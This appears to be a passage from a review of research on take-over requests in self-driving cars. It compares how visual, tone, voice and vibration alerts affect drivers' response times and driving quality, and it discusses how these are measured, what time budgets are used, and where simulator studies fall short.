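# Voice, visual and vibration alerts for take-over requests: response, mental load and effect on non-driving tasks

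## What a take-over request is and how a driver resumes control

A take-over request is a signal from a self-driving car that the person in the driver's seat must start driving again. Many self-driving cars can drive themselves only under set conditions, for example on a motorway in clear weather. While those conditions hold, the driver may read, make calls or watch a film. When the conditions are about to end, the car sounds a tone, shows a message, plays a spoken instruction or shakes the seat, and the driver has a few seconds to look up and take the wheel. Since about 2015, engineers and psychologists have intensively studied how long drivers need to do this and which alert (the physical signal that carries the request) gets them driving again quickly and safely, mostly using driving simulators.

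SAE International, an engineering association that writes standards for the car industry, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (the car drives everywhere, in all conditions). *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) summarises the levels relevant to take-over requests. At Levels 1 and 2, the system helps with steering and speed, but the driver remains responsible and must watch the road and step in when something goes wrong, even without a warning. At Level 3, conditional automation, the car does all the driving within its "operational design domain", the roads, speeds and weather it was designed for. The driver need not watch the road but must respond when the car issues a take-over request. The SAE standard describes this driver as "receptive" to requests and to obvious vehicle failures, so the driver may read but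 not sleep.

A Level 3 car needs a driver who can take over because it can't handle every situation. It can foresee some limits, such as the exit at the end of the motorway stretch where it can drive itself. Others arise suddenly, such as when a sensor fails, lane markings disappear or a crash blocks the lane. If the driver doesn't respond to the take-over request, the car acts to reduce the risk, for example by slowing down. Wu and colleagues note that one car doing this barely disturbs traffic, but many doing it at once could cause jams or collisions.

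Take-over alerts can be seen, heard or felt. A visual alert is a light, symbol or text, usually on the instrument panel or windscreen. A tone is a non-speech sound such as a beep, and a voice message gives the request in spoken words. A vibration alert shakes a part of the car that touches the driver's body, such as the seat or seat belt. A single-sense alert uses only sight, hearing or touch, and a combined alert uses two or three at once. In the pooled experiments, drivers responded to sound or vibration sooner than to a light alone, though how much sooner depends on what the researchers timed.

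### From the alert to stable driving

A driver is playing a puzzle on her phone when a tone sounds. She hears it, recognises what it means and looks up. She puts the phone down and moves her hands to the wheel and her feet to the pedals. Meanwhile she works out what is ahead, perhaps checks a mirror, and decides what to do. Then she brakes or steers, and some seconds later she is driving normally. These steps overlap, so her hands may well be on the wheel before she knows why the car alerted her.

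Researchers time these steps separately. In a 2021 review, *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues counted the measures used in 71 experiments. All times below start at the take-over request.

| Step | Measure | Ends when | Experiments (of 71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the alert | Gaze reaction time | the eyes first leave the non-driving task | 3 |
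| Eyes on the road | Road fixation time | the eyes first rest on the road scene | 6 |
| Hands on the wheel | Hands-on or foot-on-pedal time | a hand touches the wheel or a foot the pedal | 14 |
| Understanding the scene | Side-mirror time | the driver first glances at the side mirror | 3 |
| Switching the automation off | Notification response time | a button, pedal or wheel input ends automated driving | 30 |
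| First steering or braking | Take-over time | wheel or pedal passes a set threshold | 25 |
| Finishing the manoeuvre | Lane-changing time | the lane change is complete | 3 |

The driver's understanding of the situation has the weakest measure, because a glance at the mirror shows that she looked but not what she took in. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a systematic review of 100 articles, cites experiments in which drivers returned their hands to the wheel about equally fast whatever the traffic situation, probably because the movement is close to a reflex. A short hands-on time is therefore weak evidence that the driver is ready to make a decision.

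Take-over time is the most quoted number in the field, but the same take-over can yield a short or a long time depending on how a study defines its end point. An ISO technical report on drivers in automated cars defines take-over time as the interval from the request to the start of manual driving. Some researchers end the interval at the first sign of physical readiness, such as a press of the button that ends automation. Others, including Liang and colleagues, end it at the first deliberate steering or braking, but they use different thresholds. The most common rule is a steering-wheel angle of 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed 10% of the way, but Cao and colleagues list ten end points, including steering thresholds of 0.25 and 10 degrees and a brake threshold of 0.036%. A driver may turn the wheel 0.25 degrees just by gripping it, but she will not turn it 10 degrees until she has decided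 to swerve, and she may never do so if she brakes instead.

An average take-over time can combine different end points. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 520 mean times from 129 experiments, whether the end point was braking, steering or a button press. The overall mean was 2.72 seconds, and individual means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which the request started a 60-second countdown, so drivers had no reason to hurry. Level 3 experiments averaged 2.80 seconds and Level 2 experiments 2.14. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Level 3 times were longer because those experiments had longer warnings, less urgent situations and more handheld tasks.

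Besides response time, researchers measure take-over quality, which is how safely and smoothly the driver steers and brakes after taking control. Cao and colleagues sort the measures of quality into five groups: margin to the obstacle, speed and acceleration, position in the lane, steering, and braking. Margin is usually measured as the minimum time to collision, the shortest time to impact at any point, assuming that the car and obstacle hold their speeds. For lane position, researchers mostly report how much the car varies around its average position. A take-over can score well on one measure and badly on another. For example, a driver who brakes hard keeps a long time to collision but frightens everyone in the car. A fast take-over is not necessarily a good one, since short response times tend to occur in emergencies, where drivers also brake and swerve hardest. Liang and colleagues collected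 38 indicators of take-over outcomes and found no accepted standard among them.

Drivers take longer to regain stable control than most of these measures cover. In *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024) analysed 704 take-overs by 58 drivers, who played a number puzzle on a smartphone while a simulated car drove them through a town. They divided the seconds after each take-over into short windows and counted a signal as stable once it no longer differed from any later window. Drivers' eyes settled on the road after about two seconds. Steering took about eight seconds to settle and speed eight to ten, while skin conductance, a sign of arousal, had not settled by the end of the period analysed. The route surely required some of the steering, because the car handed over before crossings, a lane change and a parking space. Even so, eight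 seconds is longer than many experimenters allow for the whole take-over.

### How much time the car leaves

The time budget is the time between the take-over request and the moment by which the driver must be in control, such as when the car would reach a crashed vehicle in its lane. At 120 km/h a car covers 33 metres each second, so a 7-second budget means the request comes 233 metres before the obstacle. If the driver first steers or brakes after 2 seconds, the car has already travelled 67 metres, which leaves 167 metres, or 5 seconds at unchanged speed, to change lanes or stop.

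The table applies the same calculation to slower responses. A car that brakes evenly to a halt covers half the distance it would have covered in the same time at full speed, so the driver must decelerate at a rate equal to the speed divided by twice the time left.

| First steering or braking after | Road left | Time left at 120 km/h | Even braking needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 167 m | 5 s | 3.3 m/s² |
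| 3 s | 133 m | 4 s | 4.2 m/s² |
| 4 s | 100 m | 3 s | 5.6 m/s² |
| 5 s | 67 m | 2 s | 8.3 m/s² |

The last figure is roughly what good tyres can deliver on a dry road. Slowing down automatically while the alert sounds would give the driver more room, but many experimental cars do not do this.

The 7-second budget comes largely from *Take over!*, a 2013 paper in which Gold, Damböck and colleagues compared budgets of 5 and 7 seconds in a moving simulator. Drivers who were busy with a visually demanding task took over after 2.10 seconds on average with the 5-second budget and 2.89 seconds with the 7-second budget. Other experiments have shown the same pattern, and in the pooled data of Zhang and colleagues, drivers with a large budget took 1.35 seconds longer than drivers with a small one. When people have time, they check their mirrors and settle into the seat before they touch the controls,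 so a slow take-over doesn't necessarily mean the alert was bad.

Liang and colleagues tabulate eleven experiments that tested time budgets from 2 to 60 seconds and recommended budgets from 5 to 15 seconds. They subtract the average take-over time from the recommended budget and get a mean of 6.0 seconds, which they call the take-over buffer. This figure is somewhat doubtful because in eight of the eleven experiments the recommended budget was the longest or only one tested, so the recommendations partly reflect what researchers chose to test. One recommendation of 15 seconds also raises the mean; without it, the buffer is 5.3 seconds.

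From this literature, Liang and colleagues propose that outcomes follow an inverted U. Outcomes improve as the time budget grows past what the driver needs, then decline slowly once it is unnecessarily long, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. A good deal of evidence supports the improvement, and Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, in *It's about time!*, likewise found that earlier requests let drivers respond more safely to conflicts. There is less evidence for the decline. Nobody has yet fitted the curve to data, and in one experiment that the review cites, older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

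The same team then ran its own experiment, reported in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025). The researchers gave 57 drivers a 7-second budget at 100 km/h and found that driving was best, and drivers most satisfied, when 5 to 6 seconds remained after the take-over. No take-over ended in a crash, but drivers generally wanted more time. The researchers propose that a car should predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer of 5.3 to 6.35 seconds. However, because every driver had the same 7 seconds, only those who responded within 1 to 2 seconds had 5 to 6 seconds left. These drivers may have done better because they were more skilled or more alert, and the experiment cannot separate that from the benefit of extra time. On the road, Mercedes-Benz gives its Level 3 drivers 10 seconds to take over.

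### Why experiments make drivers look fast

That 2025 experiment is typical of the method. Each driver sits in a fixed simulator with three screens and practises for ten minutes. The simulated car then drives itself along a motorway while the driver does an "n-back" task, pressing a button whenever a blue box appears where it was a set number of steps earlier. After 30 to 60 seconds, the driver gets three beeps and the words "Please Take Over!" because there has been a collision ahead. The driver drops the task at once, as instructed, then pulls out, passes the wreck, returns to the lane and hands control back to the car. Each driver does this nine times.

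Several features of this routine shorten the response. Practice probably has the largest effect. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over about 1 second faster the second time than the first, and 92 of their 129 experiments tested the same people under several conditions. Drivers who could anticipate the request were faster by about another half second, although few experiments measured this. People in a simulator study expect to be interrupted more than ordinary commuters do.

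Sessions in take-over experiments are also short. In *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?*, de Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021) found a median driving time of 36 minutes, including practice, which gives drivers little chance to grow drowsy. Their evidence that this matters is mixed, since tired drivers still took over quickly in experiments lasting 1.5 to 3 hours. De Winter and colleagues suspect that practice hid the effect of fatigue.

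A driver who does nothing before the simulated crash has no take-over time, so researchers leave her out of the mean. This makes the mean too short, because it excludes the failures to respond that should worry a car maker. The mean is misleading even when every driver responds, because some take over much more slowly than the rest, and the accidents happen among these slow responses.

Simulators may also overstate take-over times, because drivers who feel no danger may not hurry. Records from real test cars do show shorter times. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 take-overs that four manufacturers reported. However, these cars usually carry a trained safety driver who is supposed to be watching the road, so the figure doesn't show how quickly someone absorbed in a film would take over.

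De Winter and colleagues object, more basically, that the standard scene may rarely occur. A car that can reliably detect a wreck 233 metres ahead should be able to brake or steer round it without help. When automation must end at a known exit or road works, the car could use its map to give the driver 20 seconds' warning or more. When the sensors miss a hazard, the car gives no alert. Humans initiated three-quarters of the disengagements in a set of 159,840 from test cars. De Winter and colleagues do not conclude that take-over requests will disappear, and they also criticise their own earlier experiments.

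Evidence from real roads remains scarce. Of the 129 experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled, five used a real car. More recently, in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues gave eight professional driving assessors take-over requests in real traffic jams, using a "Wizard-of-Oz" car, which appears to drive itself but is driven by a hidden human. Eight experts can describe how a take-over feels, but they are too few to rank alerts by response time. Simulators are still the main source for such rankings, and Zhang and colleagues argue that they may show the direction of an effect correctly even when the measured times are wrong. If drivers in one simulator respond sooner to a vibration than to a light, there is a fair chance that drivers on the road will too, but a simulator time of 2.1 seconds should not be used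 directly in car design.

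## Visual alerts

A visual alert can show a lot at once, such as why the car is handing over control, how soon, and which lane is free. If the driver misses something, she can look again. But if she is looking down at a phone, she will notice a symbol on the instrument panel only if she glances that way or sees it from the corner of her eye, whereas she can hear a beep without looking up.

Researchers have tested four main forms.

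| Form | What it can convey | What the driver must do |
|---|---|---|
| Icon or text on the instrument panel or centre screen | The reason for the request and the action needed, such as hands on the wheel | Look straight at it |
| Light strips around the windscreen, side windows or steering wheel | Urgency, through colour, and the direction of a hazard | Notice light at the edge of her vision |
| Head-up display, which projects an image onto the windscreen | Where the hazard is and which path is free | Look at the road ahead |
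| Message on the phone or tablet in use | Text, an icon or a countdown | Keep looking at the device |

Peripheral vision detects flashes and movement well but is too blurred for reading, so a light strip can draw the driver's eyes up but can't show the reason for the alert. Most signals become more annoying as they become more urgent, but Baldwin and Lewis (2014) found that a change of colour raises urgency with little extra annoyance. Van den Beukel, van der Voort and Eger (2016) drew on that finding in *Supporting the changing driver's task*, where yellow light meant "pay attention" and red light meant "take over".

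### Drivers who are looking elsewhere

Naujoks, Mai and Neukum (2014), in *The Effect of Urgency of Take-Over Requests During Highly Automated Driving*, had 16 drivers read a news magazine in a moving simulator while the car drove itself through dense motorway traffic at 50 km/h. The car requested a take-over where the lane markings ended, where temporary markings began at roadworks, and on a bend. Each time, a symbol meaning "hands on the wheel" flashed five times a second on a screen in the centre console. Half the drivers also heard a one-second tone. The researchers measured how long drivers took to put their hands on the wheel and how far the car strayed from the middle of its lane in the next 30 seconds.

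| Measure | Symbol alone | Symbol and tone |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on time, mean | 6.19 s | 2.29 s |
| Hands-on time, median | 2.04 s | 1.99 s |
| Hands-on time, 95th percentile | 20.95 s | 5.57 s |
| Largest distance from lane centre, mean | 0.84 m | 0.43 m |

The typical driver responded about as quickly without the tone as with it, since the medians differ by a twentieth of a second. The means are far apart because a few drivers took very long to respond to the symbol alone. Each column covers just over twenty take-overs, so one or two drivers largely determine the 95th percentile. Their delays still matter, because a car at 50 km/h covers about 290 metres in 21 seconds. Two drivers strayed into the next lane on the bend because they took over too late. On the straight road, where the markings ended but the car needed no immediate correction, the two alerts did not differ significantly.

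Kim, van Egmond and Happee (2021) reviewed 25 simulator studies in *Effects of User Interfaces on Take-Over Performance* and found that drivers took over slowest when the request was only visual. In one of these studies, by Razin, Matysiak and colleagues (2018), the mean time to the first driving action fell from 9.46 to 3.84 seconds when the researchers added a sound. Politis and colleagues (2015) found that drivers responded more than four seconds later to light than to sound. Yoon and colleagues (2019) found that drivers were slowest to put their hands on the wheel when the alert was only visual.

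Naujoks and colleagues caution that their result may hold only for a small symbol on the centre console. They suggest that light strips or a head-up display might catch a distracted driver's attention better.

### Light at the edge of vision

An experiment by van den Beukel and colleagues gives some support for that suggestion. Its 37 drivers sat in a simulated car that steered and braked for itself in slow motorway traffic, with a tablet at hand for news and music. The car gave a silent hazard alert where two motorways merged and another vehicle approached from the side. When the alert was an icon behind the steering wheel, 9 of 22 drivers (41%) noticed it, compared with 19 of 23 (83%) when it was a strip of light along the side of the windscreen. The system was Level 2, so the drivers knew they were supposed to supervise, and the alert required them only to pay attention. A Level 3 driver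 absorbed in a film may well miss more of these alerts.

A light can also indicate direction. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment by Borojeni, Chuang and colleagues (2016) in which drivers heard a sound while a light came on in front of them. Drivers turned the wheel sooner when the light showed which way to change lanes than when it did not. Yang and colleagues (2018) used light throughout the automated drive to show the car's intentions and possible hazards. Their drivers glanced at the road more often and trusted the car more, but did not take over significantly sooner.

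### When a picture slows the driver

Two experiments suggest that adding a visual alert to a sound can slow drivers' responses. In one, Roche, Somieski and colleagues (2019) interrupted 40 drivers who were playing a game on a tablet. According to Kim and colleagues, the drivers began to steer or brake after an average of 3.24 seconds when they only heard a sound, and 4.61 seconds when they also saw a visual signal. At 120 km/h, a car travels 46 metres in the extra 1.37 seconds, about a fifth of the distance it would cover in a 7-second time budget.

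van den Beukel and colleagues found smaller gaps in the same direction. In their scenario the vehicle in front left the lane, and the automation, which needed a vehicle to follow, asked the driver to take over. The researchers timed the first press of the accelerator. Drivers who got only a sound pressed it after 4.32 seconds on average. Drivers who also saw an icon took 4.88 seconds, and those who also saw red light strips took 5.31 seconds, though for them the seat vibrated too, so the light may not be to blame. Kim and colleagues list these differences as significant, but the original analysis found that they could easily be chance (p = 0.30).

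The researchers attribute this to drivers stopping to interpret the icon or light. Drivers need little thought to recognise a familiar beep, but they may try to work out what a symbol means. If the symbol is behind the steering wheel, their eyes may stay off the road while they do so.

The pause could be harmful, or it could be preparation if the driver uses it to learn why the car is handing over. Response times alone can't show which, because they leave out drivers who did nothing. With the sound alone, only 9 of 23 drivers took back control in this scenario, compared with 14 of 25 with the icon and 11 of 20 with the light. The fast average of 4.32 seconds for the sound alone therefore covers only the minority who understood that they had to act. The visual alerts may have helped drivers understand the request, although the difference in numbers isn't significant either (p = 0.44).

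The scenario also posed no immediate danger. In two other scenarios, drivers had to avoid a crash, and the pictures did not clearly help. Drivers collided in 7 of 48 trials with the sound alone, 6 of 47 with the icon, and 10 of 49 with the light and vibration. Seventeen of the 37 drivers said that the light version caught their attention but was too much, and the researchers suspect that it startled some of them. Still, most drivers preferred this version.

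The pause is probably worthwhile when the car hands over well before a known exit, but risky when the driver has only a few seconds. Kim and colleagues also doubt that explaining the surroundings helps in urgent situations, and recommend direct warnings or simple guidance instead.

### Drawing on the road

Augmented reality lines up a head-up image with the road, so that a coloured path seems to lie on the free lane or a marker to hang over the hazard. Kim and colleagues reviewed four experiments with such cues. None found a significant change in the time to the first steering or braking, but all found better driving afterwards. This makes sense because all the drivers also got a sound or a seat vibration, which was enough to make them look up, and the image could help only after they did.

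Lorenz, Kerschbaum and Schumann (2014) tested two images with drivers who had to deal with a crashed car in their lane. Of the 46 drivers, one group saw a red area on the road where they should not drive, another saw a green path round the wreck, and a third saw no image. All three groups first acted after about three seconds. But 80% of the drivers without an image only steered, while roughly half of those with one steered and braked, which Kim and colleagues count as safer. A quarter of the drivers who saw red braked and stayed in their lane. None of the drivers who saw green did so, and their paths round the wreck were similar to one another. Drivers seem to take the red area as a warning and the green path as a recommendation.

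*Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* (Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2019) compared three kinds of visual guidance when the right response depended on traffic. Drivers had 12 seconds before reaching a slow vehicle, and had to change lanes if the next lane was free and brake if it wasn't. A sphere marked the slow vehicle without showing what to do, a coloured carpet showed the available road, or an arrow gave the direction. The carpet and the arrow helped drivers to choose correctly and finish the manoeuvre sooner, and drivers braked sooner with the arrow than with the carpet.

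In the other two experiments, drivers with augmented reality drove more smoothly. When Langlois and Soualmi (2016) tested lane changes before motorway exits, these drivers adapted their speed more gently to slow traffic in the lane they were joining and changed lanes with more road to spare. In Lindemann and colleagues (2019), those who had to steer after a take-over, for instance at roadworks, kept a steadier position in their lane.

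These experiments are small, with 18 to 46 drivers each, and simulators make the technology look better than it is. Researchers can draw an overlay anywhere in a simulated scene, but a real head-up display covers only part of the windscreen, so van den Beukel and colleagues left head-up displays out of their comparison. The car must also detect which lane is free before it can colour it green. If it can do that, it could perhaps drive round the wreck itself, and de Winter and colleagues raise a similar objection to the standard take-over scene.

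### On the device in the driver's hands

A simpler way to get the driver to see the request is to show it on the screen she is already using. Melcher, Rauh and colleagues (2015), in *Take-over requests for automated driving*, gave 44 drivers a quiz game on a phone and asked them to take over before roadworks. The drivers took 3.78 seconds on average to respond to a sound and a message on the instrument panel, and 3.44 seconds when the request also appeared on the phone. The difference was not statistically significant.

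Lapoehn, Dziennus and colleagues (2016), in *Interaction design for nomadic devices in highly automated vehicles*, found a larger gain with a tablet. Their 33 drivers searched the screen for a circle slightly larger than its neighbours until the car sounded an alert and showed a request on the instrument panel, 10 seconds before roadworks. In one condition the request also appeared on the tablet, which stopped accepting input. Drivers took control about a second sooner with the tablet message, with 5.55 seconds left before the roadworks (the paper's "takeover time") compared with 4.49 seconds for the panel alone. Their hands reached the wheel at almost the same moment in both conditions, so the gain came between touching the wheel and pressing the button that ended automated driving.

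Early notice had a much larger effect. In a third condition, the tablet also announced the roadworks 26 seconds ahead. Drivers put their hands on the wheel with 17 seconds left and took control with 10.28 seconds left on average, so at least some took control before the request. They also drove more gently afterwards. The researchers did not test early notice on the instrument panel, so the improvement may be due more to the extra 16 seconds than to the tablet.

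Holländer and Pfleging (2018), in *Preparing Drivers for Planned Control Transitions in Automated Cars*, compared ways of showing how much automated driving remained. While 24 drivers corrected an email, sent messages or watched a video, a phone or centre screen showed a countdown in seconds, a shrinking bar, or nothing. A head-up message and beeps then requested the take-over. Neither the countdown nor the bar affected response time, which averaged 2.78 seconds. Holländer and Pfleging state that early notice improved driving, but their statistical test found no effect. Three-quarters of the drivers liked the bar best, and four of these said they could follow it from the corner of their eye. Four drivers ignored the countdown completely. Ten of the 24 wanted the request itself on the device they were using.

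The screen can also keep drivers aware of the road before any request. In an experiment by Köhn, Gottlieb and colleagues (2019), the car interrupted a film every 30 seconds to show the view ahead. Drivers then took over sooner and knew more about the traffic, though Kim and colleagues point out that the interruptions themselves, rather than the view, may have helped.

Drivers may miss a visual alert in a fixed position if they are looking elsewhere. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) proposes that the car track the driver's eyes and adapt the place and timing of the warning to what she is doing. In *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had drivers watch videos, or read news and send messages, before a take-over request appeared on a fixed tablet with a tone. The activity slightly changed the drivers' eye movements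 but not the time they took to press the take-over button. A machine-learning model used eye movements from the five seconds before the request, together with other factors, to classify take-overs by response speed. It was 82% accurate, but the test set contained only about 22 take-overs. The analysis excluded 15 of the 42 drivers, partly because the eye tracker had lost the signal or recorded incomplete data. A car that used gaze to place its alerts would need a fallback for when eye tracking fails.

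## Tones and voice messages

A driver can hear an alert whichever way she is looking, because sound from a loudspeaker fills the whole cabin. That is probably why adding a tone to a symbol shortened the slowest responses so much in the experiment by Naujoks and colleagues.

A driver who misses part of a sound can't go back to it, so most researchers keep a symbol or text on a screen while the sound plays and afterwards. The driver also has to know what the sound means. Patterson found in 1982 that listeners can learn four to six warning sounds in a few practice trials, but a modern car already beeps for parking, seat belts and lane departure, and a take-over tone has to stand out from these.

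### How a tone conveys urgency

Designers can make a tone more urgent by raising its loudness or pitch, or by shortening the gaps between its pulses. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, made two beeps for a simulator experiment with 41 drivers. The basic beep sounded once, at 50 to 70 decibels and a pitch of 200 to 300 hertz. The urgent one sounded twice in quick succession, at 80 to 90 decibels and 400 to 500 hertz. A sound seems about twice as loud when it is raised by 10 decibels, so the urgent beep was at least twice as loud as the basic one. Because the beeps differed in all three properties, comparing them can't show which property matters most.

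Van Erp, Toet and Janssen (2015) varied the gap between pulses by itself and asked people to rate signals from 1 (not urgent) to 7 (very urgent). For 0.1-second pulses, the average rating rose from 2.3 to 6.0 as the gap shrank from 1.6 to 0.1 seconds. For any given gap, people found the signal most urgent when the pulse lasted as long as the gap.

A sound that grows louder can suggest that something is approaching. In a 2011 simulator experiment by Gray, drivers braked 130 milliseconds sooner after such a warning than after one of constant loudness. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 4 metres in that time, which is not much unless it is very close to the hazard.

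Designers can also choose which side the sound comes from. In *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* (2025), 48 drivers in a simulated Level 2 car took over faster and drove better when a warning came from one side than when it had no direction. They also reported a lower workload when the sound came from the side of the free lane (7.44) than from the side of the hazard (8.25). These drivers had their hands on the wheel and were supposed to be supervising the car, so they probably needed less time to work out what the direction meant than someone looking up from a book.

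### What 1,692 people preferred

In 2015, before most people could have experienced a take-over alert in a car, Bazilinskyy, Petermeijer and colleagues paid 3,000 people 20 US cents each to complete an online survey about such alerts (*Take-over requests in highly automated driving*, 2018). Respondents listened to recordings, looked at drawings of lights and vibrating seats, and answered 67 questions. The researchers excluded everyone who misidentified a sound they had just heard or left questions unanswered, leaving 1,692 people in 91 countries.

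Four of the recordings were series of high-pitched double beeps with gaps of 2, 1, 0.75 or 0.43 seconds between the pairs. Respondents said how far they agreed that each series was urgent, from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Their average ratings followed Stevens' power law, a rule from the psychology of perception under which the felt strength of a signal grows as a power of its physical strength:

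U = k × r^0.66

Here U is the perceived urgency, r is the number of beep pairs per second and k is a constant. Doubling the rate multiplies the urgency by 2^0.66, or about 1.6. The published ratings allow a rough check. Each pair lasts 0.58 seconds, so the slowest series has one pair every 2.58 seconds and the fastest has one every 1.01 seconds, a rate 2.55 times as high. The formula predicts that urgency rises by a factor of 1.86, and the ratings rose from 2.28 to 4.20, a factor of 1.84.

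The close fit is only limited evidence for the formula, because a curve with two adjustable numbers will often pass near four points. The formula would also give a rating of 6.6 for a series twice as fast as the fastest one, but the scale ends at 5. Laboratory experiments have produced exponents of 0.61, 0.47 to 0.77 and, in one case, 1.35. The exponent therefore depends on the sounds and on how people rate them, but faster beeps seemed more urgent in all these experiments.

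Of the survey's rising sounds, respondents rated the one that took five seconds to reach full volume as most urgent, at 3.17, against 2.52 for the one that took one second. Bazilinskyy and colleagues had expected the one-second sound to seem more urgent because it would suggest a faster approach. They suspect that the one-second rise was too short for people to notice, and point out that the listeners had no approaching object in view.

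Respondents also chose an alert for each of five situations, and they could combine sound, vibration and a visual message as they liked.

| Situation, from least to most urgent | Most popular alert | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway exit | Sound | 28% |
| Lane change to pass a slow vehicle | Sound | 23% |
| Roadworks | Sound and vibration | 26% |
| Failure of the automation | Sound, vibration and visual message | 41% |
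| Accident just ahead | Sound, vibration and visual message | 46% |

The most popular choice in every row included sound, but no choice was chosen by a majority of respondents. More than a third also wanted a sound alone to confirm that the car was ready to drive itself again.

When asked which sounds a take-over request should use, people preferred a female voice saying "Please take over!" (3.60 out of 5), followed by a male voice saying the same words (3.34). They liked a car horn least (2.27), and 893 of them picked it as the most annoying of five sounds. People also found the voices urgent, with 518 choosing the male voice as the most urgent sound, 495 the female voice and 435 the horn.

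That result favours speech, but the comparison was somewhat unequal, because a bell or a beep, unlike a spoken message, means "take over" only to people who have learned that it does. The respondents also weren't driving. They heard the recordings on their own loudspeakers while imagining that they were distracted. The survey measured what people wanted, so it can't show which sound would have got them driving soonest.

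### What words cost in time and road

A voice message can include both the action and the reason for it, such as "Take over, roadworks ahead", but the driver hears it word by word while the car keeps moving. At 120 km/h, the car travels 100 metres during a 3-second message, more than two-fifths of the distance it covers in a 7-second time budget.

Suppose a driver needs 2 seconds to start braking once she knows what to do. If she recognises a tone at once, she brakes with 167 metres left and must decelerate at 3.3 m/s² to stop in time, which is firm but ordinary braking. If she waits for the end of a 3-second message, she brakes with 67 metres left and must decelerate at 8.3 m/s², which is close to the limit for good tyres on a dry road.

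Shorter wording makes the message much quicker. In *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems*, the whole request was "take over please", which took 1.1 seconds, during which a car would travel 37 metres at the same speed. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024), a study of people supervising drones, used a beep, a short silence and then a spoken explanation. The whole signal lasted 4 to 6 seconds with full sentences but only 3 to 4 seconds with sentence fragments. The drone operators had 17 seconds in all, which was enough for either version.

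Bate concluded in 1969, from work on cockpit warnings, that people tend to listen to a whole spoken message before they act. A more recent simulator experiment with 24 drivers, *Conversational voice agents are preferred and lead to better driving performance*, suggests otherwise. Its requests lasted 2.4 to 3.0 seconds and put the action first, as in "Take over immediately. Road construction ahead." Drivers switched the automation off after about 1.4 seconds on average, before the voice had finished giving the reason.

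These drivers had only 4.5 seconds before the hazard, and each took over 16 times. After the first few requests, they probably responded to the start of the voice, much as they would to a beep. A driver who hears a request twice a year may well listen for longer. In either case, it seems sensible to state the action before the reason when time is short, so that a driver who moves early has already heard what to do.

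### A tone, then words

The usual compromise is a short tone to get the driver's attention, followed by a spoken explanation. The drone study and a 2025 simulator study of drivers who had been asleep, *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, both used this order. In the 2025 study, the car raised the reclined seat, sounded a tone and asked the driver aloud to take over promptly because the automation would end in 30 seconds. The speech was not repeated, but the tone became more urgent, sounding every 5 seconds and then continuously for the last 5. If the driver still did nothing, the car stopped with an alarm sounding.

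In *Driver compliance to take-over requests with different auditory outputs in conditional automation*, Forster, Naujoks and colleagues (2017) tested what spoken words add to an alert. Seventeen drivers sat in a moving simulator and read a weekly magazine while the simulated car drove itself at 130 km/h. They expected questions about the magazine afterwards. Each driver made two trips of about 10 minutes and had to take over once per trip, where yellow temporary lane markings appeared beside the white ones.

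The car gave 20 seconds' notice, or about 720 metres. Two short beeps sounded, and a head-up display showed that the lane ahead was unclear. On one of the two trips, a recorded female voice also said in German, "Unclear lane ahead, please take over soon", which took 3.5 seconds. After 7 seconds, a request to take over appeared on the display without any sound, and after 14 seconds, three more beeps came with an urgent version of the request. The voice gave only information that was already on the display.

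The researchers timed four steps from the first beeps.

| Step | Tone only | Tone and speech | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look at the road | 1.29 s | 1.42 s | No |
| At least one hand on the wheel | 7.84 s | 5.66 s | Yes |
| Magazine put away, both hands free | 9.12 s | 6.13 s | Yes |
| Automation switched off | 9.86 s | 8.26 s | No |

Drivers looked up equally fast because the same beeps came first on both trips. Speech helped later, when they had to work out what the beeps meant and decide to stop reading. The message had ended by then, since even the faster of these averages is longer than 3.5 seconds. Drivers switched off the automation 1.6 seconds sooner with speech, but the sample was so small that this could be chance.

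One driver who was reading a magazine accounts for part of the largest gap. On the tone-only trip, this driver switched off the automation while still holding the magazine and put it down after 25.3 seconds. Without that value, the tone-only average for free hands would be about 8 seconds instead of 9.12, and speech would still be faster by roughly 2 seconds.

The order of the trips matters more. Drivers who had only the tone on their first trip were much faster on the second, when they also heard speech. Drivers who heard speech first took about the same time on both trips. Forster and colleagues explain that the voice taught this second group what the display meant, so they no longer needed the voice. Practice could produce much of the same pattern, since it would add to the benefit of speech in the first group and cancel it in the second. Practice alone fits less well, because it should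 have made the drivers who heard speech first clearly faster on their second trip, with only the tone, but they weren't.

If the learning explanation is right, speech helps most on the first few take-overs, when the driver doesn't yet know what the tone and the display mean. Forster and colleagues deliberately told their drivers nothing about either. An owner who has heard the same two beeps for a year may gain much less from speech, but someone who has just hired the car might gain as much as those drivers did.

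Sixteen of the 17 drivers preferred the version with speech, which scored 92 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, compared with 74 for the tone alone. The experiment did not measure how well they drove, because nothing on the road required them to steer or brake hard. It therefore supports using speech for an announced, unhurried handover but provides little evidence about emergencies. Hong and Yang (2022) have since tested speech and tones as parts of larger combined alerts.

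### Announcing the request in stages

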